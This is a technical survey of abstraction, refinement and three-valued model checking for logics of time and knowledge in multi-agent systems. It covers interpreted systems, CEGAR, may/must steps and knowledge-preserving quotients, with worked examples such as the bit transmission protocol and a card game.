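# Abstraction, refinement and three-valued model checking of what agents know

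## Knowledge as what holds in every indistinguishable reachable state

Model checking automatically decides whether a system meets a specification. An engineer describes the system's possible states and the steps between them in a modelling language, and writes the specification as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then determines whether the formula is true of the system. Early model checkers handled only properties about time, such as that two trains never share a tunnel or that every request eventually gets an answer. Since the early 2000s, model checking has also covered what the parts of a system know. A specification can now require that a train in the tunnel knows the other train is outside it, or that an eavesdropper never learns a key.

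An agent is any part of a system that has its own state, such as a robot, a computer process or a player in a game. Roughly, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation compatible with the agent's own state. A computer can check this by going through the situations, but there are usually too many, so researchers have looked for ways to merge many states into one and check the smaller system instead. But merging changes which situations an agent can rule out, so it can change what the agent appears to know.

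### Interpreted systems

The standard model of such a system is the interpreted system. Three groups arrived at it independently between 1985 and 1990, according to Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*: Parikh and Ramanujam, Rosenschein, and Halpern and Moses (2000), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper whose journal version dates from 1990. In the form that Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, use, each agent i has

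- a set of local states, where a local state is all the information the agent has at a moment;
- a set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may perform in each local state;
- an evolution function, which gives the local states the agent can move to, depending on its present one and on the actions of all the agents, its own included.

The system also has a set of initial states and a valuation, which determines which basic propositions (atoms) are true in each state.

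A global state g consists of one local state g_i for every agent i. Many versions add an environment, which has states and actions like an agent but is ascribed no knowledge. A joint action consists of one action for each agent. The system can step from g to g′ if, for some joint action and every agent i, the protocol allows i's part of the joint action at g_i and the evolution function can take g_i to g′_i under the joint action. These steps make up the global transition relation. A path is an infinite sequence of such steps, a run is a path that begins in an initial state, and a global state is reachable if it lies on some run.

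The bit transmission protocol, a standard example that Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) work through in full in *MCMAS*, shows how these ideas fit together. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver across a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has come back, so it has four possible values. The receiver's local state is "empty", "got 0" or "got 1". The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, then does nothing. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, then sends acknowledgements forever. Leaving the channel aside, only six of the twelve combinations of local states are reachable. For example, a sender holding 1 never occurs together with a receiver that got 0.

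### What it is to know something

Two global states are indistinguishable to agent i, written g ~_i g′, if the agent's local state is the same in both. A reachable global state, considered as a possibility that an agent may or may not be able to rule out, is called a point here. (Older papers use the word for a run together with a time.) The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows that φ", has this truth condition:

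K_i φ is true at a point g if and only if φ is true at every point g′ such that g ~_i g′.

A receiver that got 0 knows that the bit is 0, because the sender's bit is 0 at every point where the receiver has that local state. It does not know whether its acknowledgement has arrived, because at some of those points the sender has received it and at others the sender is still waiting.

Common knowledge is defined using the same indistinguishability relation. A group has common knowledge of φ if everyone in it knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Formally, φ must be true at every point that can be reached from the present one by a chain of steps, each between points that some member of the group cannot tell apart. Suppose the bit is 0 and the sender has received the acknowledgement. The sender then knows that the receiver knows the bit, but the two still lack common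 knowledge of it, because three such steps lead to a point where the bit is 1. The receiver cannot tell the present point from one where the sender is still waiting for the acknowledgement. A waiting sender cannot tell whether the receiver has received the bit, and a receiver that has not received it cannot tell whether it is 0 or 1.

An even smaller system shows how much depends on the word "reachable". The environment holds a variable x with values 0 to 3, which starts at 0 and changes by the steps

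0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 3, 3 → 3.

There is one agent with a single local state, so it observes nothing. Of the four global states, only x = 0 and x = 1 are reachable, since no step leads from either to 2 or 3. The agent cannot tell these two states apart, so it knows whatever is true in both. It knows that x ≠ 3, but even when x is 0 it does not know that x = 0, because that is false in the other state. If the definition ranged over all four global states, the agent would not know that x ≠ 3 either, because its local state would be the same if x were 3.

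### Adding time, and the universal fragment

Specifications usually combine knowledge with time. The temporal operators come from computation tree logic (CTL), in which a state may have several futures:

- AX φ is true at g if φ holds at the next state on every path from g.
- AG φ is true at g if φ holds at every state on every path from g, with g itself included.
- AF φ is true at g if every path from g has φ holding at some state on it, now or later.

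In the small system, at x = 0, AX(x = 1) and AG(x ≠ 3) are true and AF(x = 3) is false. AG K(x ≠ 3) is also true, which means that the agent knows that x ≠ 3 and will always know it.

CTLK is the logic that adds K_i and the group operators to CTL. Negation can appear anywhere in a CTLK formula, so the logic can also express existential claims such as EF φ ("φ may come about"), which abbreviates ¬AG¬φ. ACTLK is the universal fragment of CTLK. Its formulas are built from atoms and negated atoms using "and", "or", K_i and the temporal operators that begin with A, so they can only express claims about all paths and all indistinguishable points. Cohen and colleagues leave common knowledge out of ACTLK.

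Everyday claims fall on both sides of this line, and not always where one would expect. With p, q, "sent" and "act" as atoms:

| Claim | Formula | In ACTLK? |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever p, the agent knows q | AG(p → K_i q) | yes |
| Whenever i sends j a message, i will eventually know that j knows it did | AG(sent → AF K_i K_j sent) | yes |
| The agent always knows whether q | AG(K_i q ∨ K_i ¬q) | yes |
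| The agent acts only when it knows q | AG(act → K_i q) | yes |
| Whenever the agent knows q, it acts | AG(K_i q → act) | no |
| The agent does not know q | ¬K_i q | no |
| The agent never learns q | AG ¬K_i q | no |
| The agent may come to know q | EF K_i q | no |

The fifth row is easy to misjudge because "if A then B" is short for "not A, or B", which puts a knowledge claim in the "if" part under a negation.

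The excluded claims are often the ones people care about. Lomuscio and Penczek discuss a protocol in which three cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who did. Saying that a non-payer learns that someone at the table paid is a claim of knowledge. Anonymity is a claim of ignorance, namely that she does not know which of the others paid. The early abstraction methods for knowledge also could not carry claims of ignorance over from a merged system to the original.

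### Knowledge depends on the whole set of runs

An agent's knowledge depends on every reachable state it cannot distinguish from the present one, not just on the present state or the run actually taking place. Suppose a designer adds the step 1 → 2 to the small system. At the start, x is still 0 and the agent is still in its only local state. But states 2 and 3 are now reachable, so the agent no longer knows that x ≠ 3, even though the actual run may never reach 3.

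Extra runs can add points but never remove any, so the truth condition for knowledge, "φ is true at every indistinguishable point", becomes harder to satisfy. Adding a run can therefore destroy knowledge of a plain fact, meaning one whose truth at a state depends on that state alone, but can never create it. It can create knowledge of other facts. With the extra step in place, the agent knows that x may some day be 3 and that it does not know x ≠ 3, both of which were false before.

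*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) uses two robots, Alice and Bob, to show that the possible combinations of knowledge also depend on the runs. Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but knows that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false. This is impossible if p is a fact about the weather and the robots first observe the weather and then exchange honest, reliable messages, forgetting nothing. If p were false, Bob could truthfully report "I don't know p", and Alice would conclude that p is false. But two robots with no information about the weather cannot discover it by talking, so p must be true. The same reasoning holds at every point Alice cannot rule out, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption.

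Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends a greeting and Bob receives it, so Bob knows that the line works. Alice does not know this, but she knows that if the line were dead, Bob could not tell whether it had failed or she had sent nothing. This situation was impossible in the earlier system. The argument against it fails here because the new system has no run in which the line is dead and Bob's report gets through.

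What an agent knows also depends on how much it remembers. *MCK*, by Gammie and van der Meyden, distinguishes three interpretations of "knows". Under the observational interpretation, the agent has only its current observation. Under the clock interpretation it also has the time, and under perfect recall it has the full record of its observations. The choice can reverse the result of a check. In the original small system, x is 0 at every even tick, so an agent with a clock would know that x = 0 at those ticks, while the agent without one never does. Gammie and van der Meyden give the example of a robot that moves forward one position at a time, has a sensor that may be off by one, and is supposed to halt in a goal region between positions 2 and 4. Under the observational interpretation, the robot knows it is in the goal region exactly when the sensor reads 3 or more. This no longer holds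 with perfect recall, because after two steps the robot can work out its position by counting, whatever the sensor reads.

Lomuscio and colleagues call the observational reading the standard one, and the truth condition above uses it. A designer can still give an agent memory under this reading by storing a bounded record in the agent's local state, though this increases the number of states.

### Information, not belief or ability

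"Knows" means less here than it does in ordinary use. K_i φ means only that φ is true whenever agent i is in its present local state, on any run. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external because a system designer uses it to reason about a process, while the process itself cannot answer questions based on it. They contrast it with an older approach in artificial intelligence, which ascribes knowledge to a machine according to what its data structures store. The external notion does not require anything to be stored in a readable form.

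Some consequences of this definition are strange when applied to human knowledge. The agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including those that no feasible computation would find. If it does not know something, it knows that it does not. Whatever it knows is true, whereas beliefs can be false. Gammie and van der Meyden therefore distinguish their checker from earlier ones whose "belief" operators lacked this information-based meaning.

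An agent can also know q without being able to act on it. The agent in the small system knows that x ≠ 3, although it has only one local state, no memory and no decisions to make. Whether an agent acts on its information is a property of its protocol and must be specified separately, as in the fifth row of the table.

### Too many states

MCMAS and MCK, two widely used tools for these checks, each take a description of the agents and their environment together with a list of formulas, and report whether each formula holds. In *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) name MCK as the first checker available for logics of time and knowledge. To evaluate K_i φ, MCMAS first computes the states where φ is false, then collects every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of those. The agent knows φ at the remaining reachable states. In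 the small system, the formula x = 0 is false at 1 and the agent cannot distinguish 0 from 1, so MCMAS collects both states and the agent knows x = 0 at no reachable state.

This is easy with two reachable states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description, a difficulty known as state explosion. MCMAS reduces the problem by storing sets of states as compressed Boolean formulas (binary decision diagrams), and Lomuscio and Penczek put its practical limit at around 10^12 reachable states, depending on the example. Even a card game can exceed that. In one described by Cohen and colleagues, two players receive nine cards each from a pack of ten red and ten black cards and play them one against another, while a third agent keeps the score. Each player remembers every move. The game has about 3·10^18 reachable states, some three million times the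 limit.

Most of those states differ in ways that don't affect the answer to the question asked. Every red card beats every black one, so a player who holds only red cards is bound to win, and she knows it. This is true whichever nine of the ten red cards she holds and whatever order she plays them in, but the model has a separate state for every variation.

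## Merging states to check temporal properties, 1994 to 2006

Engineers who verify circuits and programs faced state explosion long before anyone model-checked knowledge, and merging states was one of their main remedies. Between 1994 and 2006, they worked out which verdicts on a merged system also hold for the original when the claims being checked are only about time. None of their methods has a knowledge operator, but later work on knowledge builds on them.

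### Existential abstraction

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, divide the states of the system under verification (the concrete system) into cells, and treat each cell as one state of a smaller, abstract system. Two rules determine how the abstract system behaves:

- A cell is initial if at least one concrete state in it is initial.
- There is a step from one cell to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a step to at least one concrete state in the second.

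This construction has the name existential abstraction, because the existence of a single concrete step is enough to create an abstract one.

In the small system of the previous section, a variable x starts at 0 and changes by the steps 0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 3 and 3 → 3. Merging 1 with 2 gives three cells:

A = {0}, B = {1, 2}, C = {3}.

The abstract steps are A → B (because of 0 → 1), B → A (because of 1 → 0), B → C (because of 2 → 3) and C → C (because of 3 → 3).

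The concrete system has only one run, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The abstract system has the matching run A, B, A, B and so on, but it also has runs that begin A, B, C. These are spurious, meaning that no concrete run corresponds to them. The concrete run enters B at x = 1, but a step from B to C can only start at x = 2, and no step leads from 1 to 2. An abstract system that has every behaviour of the concrete one, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation.

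### Why universal claims carry over

The relation between the two systems is called simulation. An abstract system simulates a concrete one if it is possible to assign partners to the concrete states so that

- every initial concrete state has an initial partner;
- a state and its partner make the same atoms true;
- whenever the concrete system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from the partner of s to a partner of s′.

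With existential abstraction, the partner of a concrete state is its cell. The second condition restricts which states can share a cell. States 1 and 2 agree on whether x = 0 and whether x = 3, so B satisfies this condition for formulas built from those two atoms. They disagree on whether x = 1, so checking a formula that mentions x = 1 requires a different division into cells.

Suppose that AX φ is true at the cell of s, and that we already know the simpler formula φ is true at every state in a cell whenever it is true at the cell. For any concrete step from s to s′, the third condition guarantees an abstract step from the cell of s to the cell of s′, so φ is true at the cell of s′ and therefore at s′. This holds for every step from s, so AX φ is true at s. AG and AF work the same way, because every concrete path has a matching abstract path, so whatever holds on all the abstract paths also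 holds on all the concrete ones. Clarke and colleagues prove this for the whole universal fragment of the logic CTL*, which contains the universal fragment of CTL.

If a universal formula is true in the abstract system, it is also true in the concrete system, but the converse does not hold. For example, AG(x ≠ 3) is true in the concrete system but false at A, because of the spurious run through C. A universal formula that is false in the abstract system may therefore be false in the concrete system too, or false only because states were merged.

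Merging can still save a great deal of work. Clarke and colleagues verified a pipelined arithmetic circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. They also checked a 16-bit multiplier that was too hard for their model checker without abstraction. They replaced one factor and the output by their remainders modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, one modulus at a time. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the five remainders determine any number below 110,880, the product of the moduli, which covers every 16-bit number because the largest is 65,535. The checks took just under half an hour. But a multiplier that always reported an overflow would have passed them, so the researchers needed a second abstraction, which kept only the rough size of each number, to check the overflow signal.

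Applying the second rule above exactly requires a representation of all the concrete steps, which may be too large to build. Clarke and colleagues instead derive the abstract steps directly from the program text, one operation at a time. This may add steps that the rule does not require, but they only make the over-approximation coarser, and universal formulas that are true in the abstract model still hold in the concrete one.

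### Choosing the cells with predicates

In predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997, the user picks a list of conditions (predicates) on the program's variables and merges all states that satisfy the same ones. The predicates "x = 0" and "x = 3" give exactly the cells A, B and C. A list of n predicates gives at most 2^n cells, so it can turn even a program with infinitely many states into a finite abstract system. In *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, Grumberg names predicate abstraction as the most commonly used form of existential abstraction for software. For hardware, she names localization reduction, which keeps some variables in full and ignores the rest.

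Predicates often depend on each other, which leaves some combinations empty. For example, if x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, the predicates x = y, x < y and y = 2 divide the nine pairs of values into five cells, whereas three independent predicates would give eight. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a cell, while (2, 2) has its own because it is the only pair that satisfies both x = y and y = 2.

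### Counterexample-guided refinement

The cells chosen at the start are often too coarse. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the search for better ones. Their loop, now generally known as CEGAR, has four steps:

1. Build an initial abstract system, using predicates from the specification and from the conditions in the program.
2. Check the universal formula on it. If the formula is true, it is true of the concrete system, and the loop ends.
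3. Otherwise the model checker produces a counterexample, an abstract run on which the formula fails. Test whether any concrete run corresponds to it. If one does, report it as a real error, and the loop ends.
4. If none does, split a cell so that the spurious run disappears, and return to step 2.

The test in step 3 follows the abstract run through the concrete system, keeping track of the set of concrete states that are still possible. For AG(x ≠ 3), the counterexample is A, B, C. The set starts as {0}. The states of B that one step from 0 can reach are {1}. The states of C that one step from 1 can reach are none, so the run is spurious and the trouble lies in B. The two states there play different roles: 1 is a dead end, which the run can reach but from which it cannot go on to C, and 2 is the state responsible for the abstract step B → C, although no run reaches it. Step 4 has to put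 them in separate cells. Once it does, no abstract run reaches C, and AG(x ≠ 3) comes out true. (In such a small system, splitting B gives back all four original states. The method pays off when most cells never need splitting.)

Some counterexamples are loops. Clarke and colleagues use a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and merge green and yellow into "go". The claim that the light always turns red again fails in the abstract system, because "go" has a step to itself and the light could apparently stay there for ever. Such an infinite run can be tested by following the loop a limited number of times, because a concrete path that visits a cell more often than the cell has states must repeat a state, which creates a real loop. The real traffic light cannot stay in "go" for three steps in a row, so the counterexample is spurious.

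If the concrete system is finite, the loop must end, since a cell containing only one state cannot be split. There are usually many ways to separate the dead ends from the states that caused the false step. Finding the one that adds the fewest cells is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues used a fast approximate method. They tried their program on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design of about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines that two state-of-the-art model checkers had been unable to handle. The program simplified 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

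### May steps, must steps and a third truth value

CEGAR works with universal formulas because an over-approximation can prove them, but it cannot prove existential ones. For example, EF(x = 3), "x may come to be 3", is true at A and false at 0, so a path in the abstract system does not show that the concrete system has one. An under-approximation, which contains only behaviour that the concrete system is sure to have, can prove that a path exists, but it may leave out the path on which a universal claim fails. Neither approximation is therefore enough on its own to check a formula such as AG EF φ, "it is always possible to get back to φ", which combines universal and existential claims.

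The solution is to put both approximations into one abstract system, with two kinds of step:

- There is a may step from cell S to cell T if at least one concrete state in S has a step to some state in T.
- There is a must step from S to T if every concrete state in S has a step to some state in T.

The states in S don't need to go to the same state in T. In the small system, all four abstract steps (A → B, B → A, B → C and C → C) are may steps, but only A → B and C → C are must steps. B has no must steps because state 1 goes to A and state 2 goes to C.

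With two kinds of step, a formula can be true (tt), false (ff) or undefined (uu) at a cell. Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, credit this semantics for abstract systems to Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt, who published on it in 2001. An atom is tt at a cell if it is true at every state in the cell, ff if it is false at every state, and uu otherwise. A cell can now contain states where an atom has different values, so x = 1 is uu at B. "Not" and "and" follow Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. The negation of uu is uu. A conjunction is ff if either part is ff, tt if both parts are tt, and uu otherwise. "Or" works the same way with tt and ff exchanged.

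For the next-step operators, the rules are:

| Formula | tt at S if | ff at S if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX φ | φ is tt at every cell to which S has a may step | φ is ff at some cell to which S has a must step | uu |
| EX φ | φ is tt at some cell to which S has a must step | φ is ff at every cell to which S has a may step | uu |

May steps cover every step that could happen, so they can prove that a property holds after every step or after none. Must steps guarantee that a step exists, so they can prove an existential claim or refute a universal one. For example, if S has a must step to T and φ is ff at T, then each concrete state in S has a step to a state where φ is false, so AX φ is false at every state in S.

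The small system shows the rules at work:

| Formula | A = {0} | B = {1, 2} | C = {3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX(x = 0) | ff | uu | ff |
| EX(x ≠ 3) | tt | uu | ff |
| EX(x = 3) | ff | uu | tt |
| AX(x = 1) | uu | uu | ff |

Every tt and ff in the table is also correct for each concrete state in the cell. The preservation theorem used by Grumberg, and by Shoham and Grumberg, guarantees this for all CTL formulas, including existential ones. It holds even if the abstract system has more may steps than it needs or lacks some must steps, because either fault can only change a definite answer to an undefined one.

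In the first three rows, uu is the only correct value at B, since the formula is true at one of B's states and false at the other. The last row shows a loss of information, because AX(x = 1) is false at both 1 and 2 but uu at B. Both states have transitions to states where x ≠ 1, but those states are in different cells, so B has no must step that would make the formula false there. Kleene's rules can lose information too. The formula "x = 1 or x ≠ 1" is true at every concrete state but uu at B, because both of its halves are uu there.

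AG(x ≠ 3) is now uu (undefined) at A. It is not tt, because may steps lead from A to C. It is not ff either, because the only must step from A leads to B, which has no outgoing must steps. A two-valued check would have returned "false" with a spurious run. In the three-valued check, a result of ff is final, and refinement starts only when the result is uu.

Shoham and Grumberg refine the abstraction by tracing the undefined value back to a cell that itself causes some of the uncertainty, either because an atom is undefined there or because a may step out of the cell is not also a must step. For AG(x ≠ 3) the cause is the step B → C, so they separate the states of B that have a step into C from those that don't. This gives {2} and {1}, the same split as before, but without following a run through the concrete system.

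### How a split can lose a must step

Splitting a cell makes the abstract system more precise if the system has only may steps, since smaller cells can only remove spurious steps. This gain is not guaranteed when the system also has must steps.

If the first abstraction of the small system had used only the predicate "x is a multiple of 3", it would have had two cells, D = {0, 3} and B = {1, 2}. Both states in B have a step into D, one to 0 and the other to 3, so B → D is a must step, and EX(x is a multiple of 3) is tt at B. Adding the predicate "x = 3" splits D into A and C, which gives the three cells used so far. Neither B → A nor B → C is a must step, because only one of the two states in B has a step into A, and only the other has a step into C. EX(x is a multiple of 3) therefore changes from tt to uu at B, even though B hasn't changed and the new system is more detailed.

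A must step requires every state in the source cell to reach the same target cell. If the target is split, the source states may reach different parts of it, in which case the must step is lost and a formula may lose its definite value. A refinement method is monotonic if every formula that was tt or ff before a split keeps its value afterwards.

In 2001, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan proposed keeping the old cells alongside the new ones. With D still there, B keeps its must step to D, and EX(x is a multiple of 3) is tt again. But Shoham and Grumberg object that the old information then concerns the old cells and the new information the new ones, with no way to combine them. For example, EX EX(x ≠ 0) remains undefined at B, although it is true at both 1 and 2 (1 goes to 0 and then to 1, and 2 goes to 3 and stays there). EX(x ≠ 0) is tt at A and at C, each of which has a must step to a cell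 without 0, but the only must step from B leads to D, where EX(x ≠ 0) is uu because D has no must step.

Shoham and Grumberg instead let a must step lead to a set of cells. B has such a hyper-transition to {A, C} because every state in B has a step to a state in A or in C. EX φ is then tt at a cell if the cell has a hyper-transition to a set where φ is tt at every cell, and AX φ is ff if it has one to a set where φ is ff at every cell. This restores the verdict that the split had lost, makes EX EX(x ≠ 0) tt at B, and changes AX(x = 1) at B from uu, as in the table, to ff.

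A system may have exponentially many hyper-transitions, so computing all of them is impractical. Shoham and Grumberg start with a few that need no extra computation. Each cell has a valid hyper-transition to the set of all cells it has may steps to, because every concrete state has a successor. After each split, the new system inherits the old hyper-transitions, with the new cells replacing the ones that were split. In the example, B → D becomes B → {A, C} without re-examining the concrete states. Shoham and Grumberg prove that this method never loses a definite answer and that, for a finite concrete system, it always reaches one.

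Shoham and Grumberg later found, in *3-Valued Abstraction* (2006), that even hyper-transitions do not extract all the precision that a given choice of cells allows. Dams and Namjoshi (2004) showed that the abstraction frameworks of the time were incomplete for existential and mixed formulas, so a program can have such a property even though no finite abstract system in those frameworks can prove it. They proposed a more powerful kind of abstract system that removes this incompleteness. That line of work led to tree automata, which Gazda and Willemse, in *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012), consider mainly of theoretical interest because computing an abstraction in that form is so complex.

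### Splitting inputs instead of states

Three-valued refinement can check more properties than CEGAR, but it has had far fewer users. Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, know of only one earlier available tool, and conjecture that the complexity of may steps, must steps and hyper-transitions is one reason.

Their example shows what CEGAR misses. A controller raises and lowers an aircraft's landing gear according to a lever. If the power fails in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever set to "up", and ends in a state from which it can never lower the gear. This doesn't happen in normal operation. The formula AG EF(gear extended) would catch the error, but it contains an existential claim inside a universal one.

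The earlier methods choose the cells first and work out the steps afterwards, so steps from states in the same cell can lead to different cells. Onderka and Ratschan start from the initial state and simulate the system forwards, giving every bit the value 0, 1 or X for "unknown". At first every input is X. Each simulated step leads to a single abstract state that covers every possible result of that step. Every concrete state covered by the source therefore has a step into the target, so every may step is also a must step. Only the atoms can be uncertain, for example when the bit that records whether the gear is up is X.

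When the answer is undefined, the method splits an input into 0 and 1 and simulates again. In the landing-gear example, a single split of the first input exposes the bug, whereas splitting states takes several rounds. Onderka and Ratschan warn that performance depends heavily on such choices, but prove that, under simple conditions, their refinement is monotonic and eventually gives a correct, definite answer. They used a tool based on the method to find a bug in a machine-code program by checking a property that CEGAR-based tools cannot check.

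### Several components and several agents

Three-valued abstraction does not require a system to have several components, but it suits systems that do. Grumberg describes a way to verify two components without building their combined system. She treats each component as an abstraction of the combined system. A component's steps are all may steps, since the other component may block them, and the atoms that belong only to the other component are undefined. If a formula is tt or ff on one component, it has the same value on the combined system. If it is undefined on both, the method combines only the parts of the two components that are relevant to the undefined answer.

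Ball and Kupferman (2006), in *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems*, treated the parts of a system as players in a game. Their specification language, the alternating μ-calculus, can express what a group of agents is able to bring about whatever the others do. Merging states may give an agent more or less power than it really has, so approximating the steps of the system as a whole is not enough to check such claims. Each agent in their abstract systems therefore has one set of transitions that over-approximates its power and another that under-approximates it. Proving that a team can win requires assuming the least power for its members and the most for their opponents, while proving that it cannot win requires the reverse.

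The semantics is again three-valued and is meant to preserve definite verdicts about what agents can achieve. The alternating μ-calculus has no operator for what agents know. Adding one requires tracking which states each agent can tell apart, and merging states changes this too. Cohen and colleagues approach this by merging each agent's local states and actions.

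## The first abstractions that preserve knowledge, 2007 to 2009, and what they lose

An abstract system for checking temporal claims only has to show which steps are possible. Claims about knowledge also require it to show which states each agent can tell apart. Between 2007 and 2009, three groups of researchers found ways to merge states and still draw reliable conclusions about what agents know.

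*Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems* (Enea and Dima, 2007) introduced several abstraction techniques for interpreted systems. It interpreted the temporal logic of knowledge with Kleene's three truth values and proved several preservation results. Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2016), in *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties*, point out that this approach does not distinguish over-approximations from under-approximations, as may and must steps do, so it preserves only the universal and existential fragments of the logic. The formula EF K_i q, "the agent may come to know q", belongs to neither fragment because EF is existential and K_i is universal.

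### Merging agents as well as states

*Refinement of Kripke Models for Dynamics* (Dechesne, Orzan and Wang, 2008) extended the distinction between may and must to knowledge. It starts from a Kripke model, which has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of links between them. A link from s to t means that at s the agent considers t possible. In an interpreted system these links follow from the agents' local states, but a Kripke model lists them explicitly.

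The method can merge agents and atoms as well as states, so one abstract agent can stand for many agents with similar uncertainties. The abstract model has two kinds of link:

- An abstract agent has a may link from cell S to cell T if at least one of the agents it stands for has a link from some state in S to some state in T.
- It has a must link from S to T only if every agent it stands for has a link from every state in S to some state in T.

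The formula K_i φ is tt at a cell if φ is tt at every cell to which agent i has a may link. It is ff if φ is ff at some cell to which the agent has a must link, and uu otherwise. Dechesne and colleagues prove that both tt and ff carry over to the original model.

The logic has no temporal operators. Knowledge changes through public announcements, which are true statements that everyone hears. After an announcement, the agents discard all states where the statement was false. In the abstract model, an announcement removes the cells where the statement is ff. Cells where it is uu stay, but they lose their incoming must links because the announcement may have removed the states that justified those links.

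One example from Dechesne and colleagues is a television station that broadcasts to paying viewers. It sends the opposite of each bit, and only registered viewers know this. The model has one atom for the signal and one for the bit that each viewer is waiting for, so ten registered and ten unregistered viewers give about two million states. Merging the registered viewers into one agent and the unregistered viewers into another leaves six cells, however many viewers there are. The abstract model shows that after the broadcast the registered viewers know the bit and the unregistered viewers do not.

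The claim about unregistered viewers is that they are ignorant, and proving it requires a must link. These viewers have no information about any atom, so their links connect every state to every other state, including states where their bit has the opposite value. Dechesne and colleagues observe that must links are therefore much more common in abstract models of knowledge than in abstract models of steps.

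Cohen and colleagues object that neither method produces a smaller multi-agent system that a model checker can take as input. Both methods approximate each agent's links directly, so the result is only a set of linked states, even if the original model comes from a description of agents with local states and protocols.

The muddy children puzzle, another example from Dechesne and colleagues, shows the problem. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she is. For three children, Dechesne and colleagues merge the eight states into five and, in one version, merge two of the children into one agent. This agent's links are no longer transitive, since it can have a link from s to t and from t to u but none from s to u. No choice of local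 states could produce such links, because an agent with the same local state in s and t, and in t and u, also has the same local state in s and u. Dechesne and colleagues left the extension to interpreted systems for later work.

### Merging each agent's local states and actions

Cohen and colleagues instead simplify each agent separately. The user decides which of an agent's local states to treat as one, and which of its actions. These choices determine the quotient, a smaller interpreted system with the same agents:

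- Each set of merged local states is one abstract local state, and each set of merged actions is one abstract action.
- The protocol allows an abstract action in an abstract local state if the original protocol allows some action in the one set in some local state in the other.
- The evolution function allows a move between two abstract local states, under an abstract joint action, if the original function allows a move between some of their members under some matching joint action.
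- An abstract global state is initial if at least one of the concrete global states in it is initial.
- An atom remains only if it has the same value at any two global states that the merging treats as one.

The usual definition of indistinguishability also applies to abstract local states, so the list doesn't need to specify which states an agent can tell apart. The quotient is therefore an ordinary multi-agent system, and adding knowledge to a specification doesn't make the quotient harder to construct.

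The construction does not specify what to merge. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying predicate abstraction to each agent's local states, or merging values of the data that those states contain, such as the cards in a hand or the content of a message. In 2009 the user still had to decide by hand what to merge.

### Why knowledge carries over

The proof extends the notion of simulation from the previous section. The three conditions on initial states, atoms and steps stay the same, except that partners only have to agree on the atoms that the abstract system has kept. Cohen and colleagues add a fourth condition, for knowledge:

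If agent i cannot distinguish the points g and s, it cannot distinguish the partner of g from some partner of s.

This condition plays the same role for K_i that the condition on steps plays for AX.

In the quotient, the partner of a global state is the abstract global state that contains it. The conditions on initial states and atoms hold by construction. For the condition on steps, suppose a joint action takes g to s. For each agent i, the protocol allows i's part of the action, and the evolution function allows the move from g_i to s_i. The abstract protocols and evolution functions therefore allow the corresponding abstract step.

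For the condition on knowledge, suppose agent i cannot distinguish g from s. Its local state is the same in both, so its abstract local state is the same in both partners. The partners are also reachable, because the conditions on initial states and steps ensure that every run to a concrete state has a corresponding abstract run to its partner. So agent i cannot distinguish the partners either.

Suppose that K_i φ is true at the partner of g, and that we already know the simpler formula φ is true at a concrete point whenever it is true at that point's partner. If agent i cannot distinguish a point s from g, then by the condition on knowledge the agent cannot distinguish their partners either, so φ is true at the partner of s and therefore at s. This holds for every such s, so K_i φ is true at g.

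Together with the argument for the temporal operators, this proves that any ACTLK formula that uses only the remaining atoms and holds in the quotient also holds in the concrete system. Cohen and colleagues don't treat common knowledge, but the same reasoning extends to it, because the condition on knowledge guarantees that every chain of indistinguishable points has a matching abstract chain.

### A card game without numbers

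Cohen and colleagues apply the method to the card game from the first section. A red card beats a black one, the higher number wins between cards of the same colour, and the player (A or B) who wins more rounds wins the game.

The abstract game removes the numbers from the cards and the record of past moves from the players' local states. A player's abstract local state is the number of red cards and the number of black cards in her hand. The score keeper is unchanged except that it can award a round to either player when both cards have the same colour. This reduces the number of reachable states from about 3·10^18 to about 5 million.

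The abstract game still contains enough detail to verify

onlyred_B → K_B(AF win_B ∧ K_A AF win_B).

This formula means that if B starts with only red cards, she knows that she will win and knows that A knows it. A can work this out by counting cards. If B has nine of the ten red cards, A has at most one, so at least eight of A's cards are black. At most two black cards are then outside A's hand, so A knows that B has at least seven red cards. A can win at most one round with her red card, and at most two more when B plays black. This argument uses only the number of cards of each colour that the players hold, which is exactly the information that the abstraction keeps.

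### One bit is enough

The other example in the paper is the bit transmission protocol, except that the sender's message can now be any value from a set D, however large. Once the sender has received an acknowledgement, it has to know that the receiver knows the value:

AG((val = d ∧ recack) → K_S K_R (val = d)), for every d in D.

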